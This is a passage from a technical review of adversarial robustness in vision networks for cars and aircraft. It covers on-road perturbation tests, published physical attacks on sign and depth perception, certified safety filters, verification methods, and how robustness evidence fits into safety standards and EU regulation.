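An average can hide rare, large errors. All but one of the camera perturbations changed at least one steering command by a sixth of a turn of the wheel or more. In the LiDAR runs, the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 metres, but it lost and regained some of them from one frame to the next. Lambertenghi and colleagues think these gaps kept the planner from settling on a path.

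Across combinations of perturbation and severity, offline steering error had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the camera system's failure rate on the road. For LiDAR, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, with a wide 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.61. Offline tests are therefore somewhat useful for ranking perturbations, but they did badly at finding the worst ones. None of the five worst camera cases offline were among the five worst on the road, and for LiDAR only two of the five were.

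The correlation is more reliable than the zero overlap, which probably matters less than it seems to. The 119 vehicle runs covered more than 50 perturbations, so most combinations can have had only one run, with a failure rate of either 0% or 100%. Dozens of combinations then tie for the highest failure rate on the road, and the top five depend on how the analysis breaks the ties.

Five camera perturbations exceeded the real-time limit of 33 milliseconds per frame, and the study reports no road results for four of them, including fog and photon noise. The noise types that did run (Gaussian, impulse and speckle) caused no failures, even at the highest severity. This fits the earlier argument that control averages out random errors, but each was run only once, so the evidence is weak.

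Lambertenghi and colleagues also fine-tuned the steering network on its original images plus one randomly perturbed copy of each. They then drove each version three times in each of four real conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. The fine-tuned network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed only one, on the wet road. In ordinary weather both completed every run, and the fine-tuned network stayed slightly closer to the reference path.

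That is a large gain from a simple method, but the method was augmentation rather than adversarial training, because the program chose each perturbation and its severity at random. The study tested no adversarially trained or certified networks. It also describes no control network given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images, so longer training may account for part of the improvement.

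All the driving took place on one 450-metre street with one car, and the steering network had been trained on that street, though in a different season. The network has eight layers and only had to steer at 20 km/h, so it is much simpler than a commercial perception system. I would trust the finding that offline and on-road results diverge more than any of the rankings.

### Physical attacks on commercial cars and cameras

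Commercial systems are closed to researchers, so attackers would usually have to design an attack on a public network and hope it also works on the car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers and used each one to design stickers against two public networks. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of method, network, car and sign type. In 28 of them, the attack failed in every run. The other two hid a stop sign from one car model in all three runs. The success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks the attacks were not designed on.

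One possible reason is memory. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only on passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. With ten independent chances to detect the sign and a 90% attack success rate at each, the sign stays hidden only 35% of the time. A false sign needs to be detected only once, so even a 10% success rate at each of the ten chances works 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published attacks to account for memory, the rates for some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less.

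Memory can't fully explain the results on these cars, because the only model that the stickers fooled had such a memory and the only model without one withstood every attack. Differences between the public networks and the manufacturers' own may matter more. The tests were also run in sunshine at 5 mph (8 km/h). At that speed a car's camera captures many more images of a sign than it would at normal speed, which probably makes the sign harder to hide.

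Repeating patterns can mislead stereo cameras, which find the same point in two images and compute its distance from the shift between them. On a fence with evenly spaced slats, the camera can match a slat in one image to the wrong slat in the other and get the distance wrong. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to make one commercial camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of these errors triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. Deep-learning depth models had a similar weakness, and existing defences didn't help. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), such errors can also arise without an attacker. The team's defence changes how the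 depth software handles repeated patterns, instead of training it on more examples of them.

A second lens doesn't necessarily provide redundancy either. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera. The camera reported a dense false surface much closer than the real one, even though the other lens was clean. Two sensors provide redundancy only if the system can detect when they disagree, and a stereo camera merges its two views into a single estimate.

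None of these attacks fits a norm-based threat model. Patch certificates cover stickers only up to an assumed size, and a sticker takes up more of the image as the car approaches. Scratches spread light across the image in a way that depends on the scene, and an ordinary slatted fence involves no perturbation.

### From a perception bound to a safe command

When a threat does fit a norm, a bound on the network's output can become part of a proof about the vehicle. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, do this while the vehicle is running, in three steps:

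1. Bound the state. When an image arrives, a verifier computes the range of states, such as position and heading, that the network could report for any image within ε of it. If an attacker changed each value by at most ε, the original image is among them. The program widens this range by the network's largest error on unperturbed images, so the true state must lie inside.
2. Propagate it. The equations of motion, with the worst allowed disturbance, give every state that the vehicle could reach under the proposed command.
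3. Override unsafe commands. If the vehicle might reach a state from which it can't be sure of staying safe, the filter substitutes another command.

The third step relies on a function V, computed in advance, which is zero or more wherever some choice of commands keeps the vehicle safe against every allowed disturbance. For a set of possible states X and a command u, the filter computes the worst case

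$$\Phi(X,u)=\min_{s\in X,\;d\in D}V\big(f(s,u,d)\big),$$

where f gives the next state and D is the set of disturbances. It accepts u if Φ is at least zero and otherwise picks the command with the highest Φ.

Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. The network estimates an offset of 6 metres to the left, the verifier's range is 4.5 to 8 metres, and the allowance for ordinary error is 0.5 metres. The true offset is then between 4 and 8.5 metres. A gentle turn might be enough from 6 metres but too late from 8.5, so the filter would command a sharper one.

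Rober and colleagues tested this task in a flight simulator with a budget of ε = 0.021, or about 5 levels out of 255. A PGD attack steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the aircraft with the filter stayed on it. For a short stretch, the range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, so no command was safe in the worst case. The theorem covers this situation. A full turn towards the centre was the best command from every position in the range, including the true position, and the aircraft could still recover from there. All 100,000 simulated trajectories they checked also stayed on the runway.

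The proof holds only if the attack stays within ε, the disturbances stay within their limits, and the vehicle starts in a safe state. A single direction of control must also help from every doubtful state in the range. If the range stretched from the left edge of the runway to the right edge, turning either way could be wrong, so the program has to check at run time that the range is small enough to rule this out.

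The weakest condition is probably the limit on the network's ordinary error, which engineers set by calibration. If they calibrate on clear days, rain or an unfamiliar runway could push the error past that limit, and the guarantee would no longer hold, even without an attack.

The method is also far from handling images from a car's camera. The test images had 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 values, and a 1920 × 1080 colour frame has 48,600 times as many. Each step took 0.032 seconds on a desktop processor, within the 0.1-second control interval. Computing V requires a grid over all possible states. With 100 points per dimension, the taxiing problem's three dimensions need a million points, and six dimensions would need a trillion. The theorem covers only a single control input, such as steering.

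### Checking the whole loop before deployment

A developer can instead try to prove in advance that a system is safe from every starting state. The verifier then needs a model of the images the camera would produce in each state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained small image generators for this purpose. Each generator takes as inputs the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of real conditions.

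Their main test was automatic braking for a stationary obstacle, with starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells. For greyscale images from an earlier generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. For colour images from their own generator, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. The other 1,825 were undecided, nearly all because the program hadn't reached them yet.

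The failures are less alarming than they look, because most of the unsafe cells result from the limits of the brakes. According to the benchmark's equations, the car can't stop in time from about 32% of the starting conditions, even if it brakes fully from the first moment.

Scale is again the difficulty. The images had 32 × 32 pixels and the state had only two variables, yet the greyscale proof took 1,043 GPU-hours. In about 10 GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network, but only 10 cells with the benchmark's larger attention-based network, which estimated distance more than twice as accurately. The guarantee also holds only for the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely these resemble simulator frames, but no proof links them to images from a real camera.

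Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, accept a weaker guarantee to use a larger vision network. They study robot arms whose fixed camera may have shifted by up to 1° and 1 mm along each axis. They freeze the image encoder, compress its output to 32 numbers, and measure how far camera shifts usually move those numbers, rather than propagating bounds through the whole network. Training then shrinks the computed range of actions for all changes of about that size.

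The final guarantee comes from sampling. They draw a random camera shift for each of 200 starting situations, record the largest change in the commanded action for each, and use the second-largest result as a limit. For a new situation and shift drawn in the same way, the change stays below that limit with at least 99% probability. On the main task, the median limit over three training runs was 0.191 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.138 with PGD training on the 32 numbers and 0.111 with their method. PGD training also made the arm too unreliable at its task in one of the runs.

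This limit applies to random shifts, so a worst-case shift within the same range could exceed it. It also compares actions only in stored situations, with the robot and the scene held fixed, so errors that build up after a changed action moves the arm could still cause a failure. All the experiments ran in simulation, and only three of the ten tasks reached the required 85% success rate with the new training.

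## How robustness evidence is used in safety standards and regulation

Before a vehicle or aircraft goes into service, its developer often has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The developer breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each can be supported by a test, a calculation or a proof. A robustness certificate can support one of the smallest claims. None of the standards and laws below seems to require such a certificate, or to set a minimum perturbation budget, robust accuracy or certified accuracy.

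### A safety argument for a pedestrian detector

The table sketches an argument for a car that brakes for pedestrians. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Claim | Source of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours. | A decision about acceptable risk |
| 2 | It has to brake for a pedestrian about once in 10 hours, so it may fail in at most one encounter in a million. | Traffic data |
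| 3 | It stops in time if the detector reports the pedestrian in at least one of ten critical frames. | Closed-loop tests |
| 4 | Misses in different frames are independent, so a detector that misses 25% of frames misses all ten about once in a million encounters. | Tests on video |
| 5 | The test frames represent the conditions the car will meet. | Data collection |
| 6 | Real disturbances change each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255. | Camera measurements |
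| 7 | On 75% of the test frames, the detector reports the pedestrian under every change of that size. | The certificate |

The certificate supplies only the last row, and only if the car runs the same network the developer verified. An uncertified frame isn't necessarily a miss, so the 25% figure is pessimistic, but other parts of the argument are much too optimistic.

The choice of ε is one of them. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of only 2 levels would put most real frames outside the certified set. A developer could measure the camera's noise and choose a larger ε to cover it, but the certified share would fall, perhaps far below 75%. Developers could easily be tempted to work backwards and pick the largest ε at which the network passes.

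An average over test frames can also hide poor coverage of the operating conditions. Suppose night frames make up 5% of the test set, and the verifier certifies 78% of the day frames but only 18% of the night frames. The average is 75%, but the detector could miss up to 82% of night frames. At that rate, it would miss all ten frames in about one night encounter in seven. A developer therefore has to specify the operating conditions before collecting data, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a process for doing so.

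Independence between frames is probably the weakest assumption. Successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, so whatever causes the network to miss the pedestrian in one frame is likely to cause a miss in the next. If the network misses the pedestrian in all ten frames in one encounter in 1,000, the car fails about once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times the target rate.

Without the certificate, the last row would rest on tests of individual frames, and the developer would have to assume that tiny changes to those frames do no harm. Certificates for a physical quantity such as blur strength fit into a safety case more easily, because engineers can measure how much blur the camera produces. Counterexamples from a verifier are also useful, as they were for the wildfire detector.

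### Standards for neural networks and road vehicles

The standard closest to the subject is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It explains how to apply formal methods, the family of proof techniques that includes the verifiers above, and defines several properties that a developer might prove. One is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A developer who uses a stability criterion has to state which inputs and outputs it covers, and the criterion has to hold for that whole set of inputs, not just for a sample of test data.

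The inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network are quantities such as distance and speed, so a developer can specify their full valid range. Nobody knows how to do this for all images of pedestrians. Developers therefore verify image networks on small sets of variations around individual test images, such as every rotation of one car photograph by up to 5°, and ISO/IEC warns that such guarantees do not extend to other images. The standard provides a method for producing evidence but does not seem to specify how much is enough.

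For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A typical case is a camera that can't see a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including glare, rain and unfamiliar scenes, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Deliberate attacks are outside the standard's scope because other documents cover cybersecurity.

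A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI in series-production vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties that a developer can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. According to ISO, it does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to contain a rule about ε. The August 2024 draft has a clause called "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", which suggests that developers are meant to derive thresholds for their own systems. A second part with general requirements might have been stricter, but in March 2026 the proposal had the stage code that ISO uses for abandoned projects.

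### Aviation guidance and rulemaking

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, gives more specific advice in its March 2024 concept paper, which separates stability from robustness. Stability concerns ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise, and developers should verify it across all the conditions in which the component will operate. Robustness concerns adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the intended conditions, and "adversarial" test cases. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they currently appear limited to local evaluations.

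The paper also suggests using optimisation-based tools to find adversarial inputs and then retraining the network on them. No other text discussed here comes as close to recommending adversarial training. The procedure is probably weaker than adversarial training itself, because the perturbed images stay fixed while the network changes.

Developers should also recheck stability and robustness on the version of the network that will run on the aircraft, and show that conversion has preserved the properties they established earlier. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. These checks address the problem that a robustness certificate can stop holding after quantisation. However, the suggested robustness tests for the converted network no longer include adversarial cases.

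The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still some time away. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, of general specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of the concept paper that extends it to reinforcement learning and to operations in which no human may be present.

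For now, EASA excludes machine learning from the most critical uses. Aviation grades components from A to E by how severe the consequences of failure would be, with A for catastrophic. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA as saying that it will initially accept machine learning only where no component is at level A or B. Even a runway detector with certified boxes would therefore probably have to start as an aid to the pilot rather than as the system that lands the aircraft.

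The US regulator, the FAA, works case by case. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes complies with existing rules. The function is at level D and the pilot makes the decision, so both sides could work out, at little risk, what evidence to expect. The case offers little guidance for networks that process camera images, which have far more inputs and no simple algorithm to check their answers against.

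The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that could eventually serve both regulators. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and don't change afterwards, up to level C. It excludes information security, so it doesn't address the white-box attacker assumed in most robustness research, although small perturbations could still count as ordinary disturbances. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

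### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. A later paragraph of the article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, names adversarial examples and requires developers to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". According to the European Commission's summary of Article 15, developers must also declare accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

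The article doesn't specify which perturbations to consider or how many errors are acceptable. Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They also try to connect the provisions' legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that the Act envisages. Until those benchmarks and methods exist, a developer could call almost any result "appropriate", and a regulator would have little basis for objecting.

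The meaning of a fixed ε in the law would depend on the size of the image, and developers might train for that value while neglecting fog. Requiring developers to justify ε from measurements before they run the verifier would probably be more useful.

Article 15 does not directly bind most makers of cars and aircraft. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems from nearly all of the Act if they belong to products covered by certain sector laws, including those on motor-vehicle approval and civil aviation. Instead, the Act amends those laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

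An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road-traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Any duty for a carmaker to prove that its pedestrian detector is robust depends on when and how the vehicle-approval rules change, so neither date is a deadline for that proof.

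### Fleet statistics as evidence

Operators of driverless cars publish crash rates, which are a very different kind of evidence. Waymo reports that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. Every step of the pedestrian argument contributes to such a rate, including the planner, the brakes, the weather and any tendency of misses to occur together, and nobody has to choose an ε to measure it. That is a major advantage, given how poorly offline scores predicted failures on the road in the Volkswagen experiment.

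Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. It covers only the places and conditions in which the cars drove, and it averages over software versions. A new perception network could behave differently and would start with no driving record.

Rare events are harder to measure. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3/n per mile. To show that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the US average, a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death. Showing a rate ten times lower takes 3 billion miles. A fleet's record therefore provides much stronger evidence about injury crashes, which are more common, than about deaths.

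Fleet statistics are even weaker evidence of robustness to attacks. A low crash rate may only mean that nobody has seriously tried to fool the cars, and an attack that works on one car may work on every car with the same network. A certificate has the advantage of holding whether or not anyone has tried the attack. The case for formal evidence is strongest for threats that engineers can define precisely and that the fleet has rarely or never encountered.

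Many failures are hard to define in terms of small changes to the input. For example, a driverless car could enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction even if its camera images were unaltered and its detector, with perfect certified accuracy, correctly reported every cone and barrier. If nobody is hurt, the failure also does not appear in injury statistics.

Regulators can use more than one kind of evidence. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its proposal would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations once a system is in service. Recordings from a car fleet could similarly supply figures that the pedestrian argument lacks, such as the camera's actual noise, the share of driving at night and how often the detector misses the same person in ten consecutive frames.
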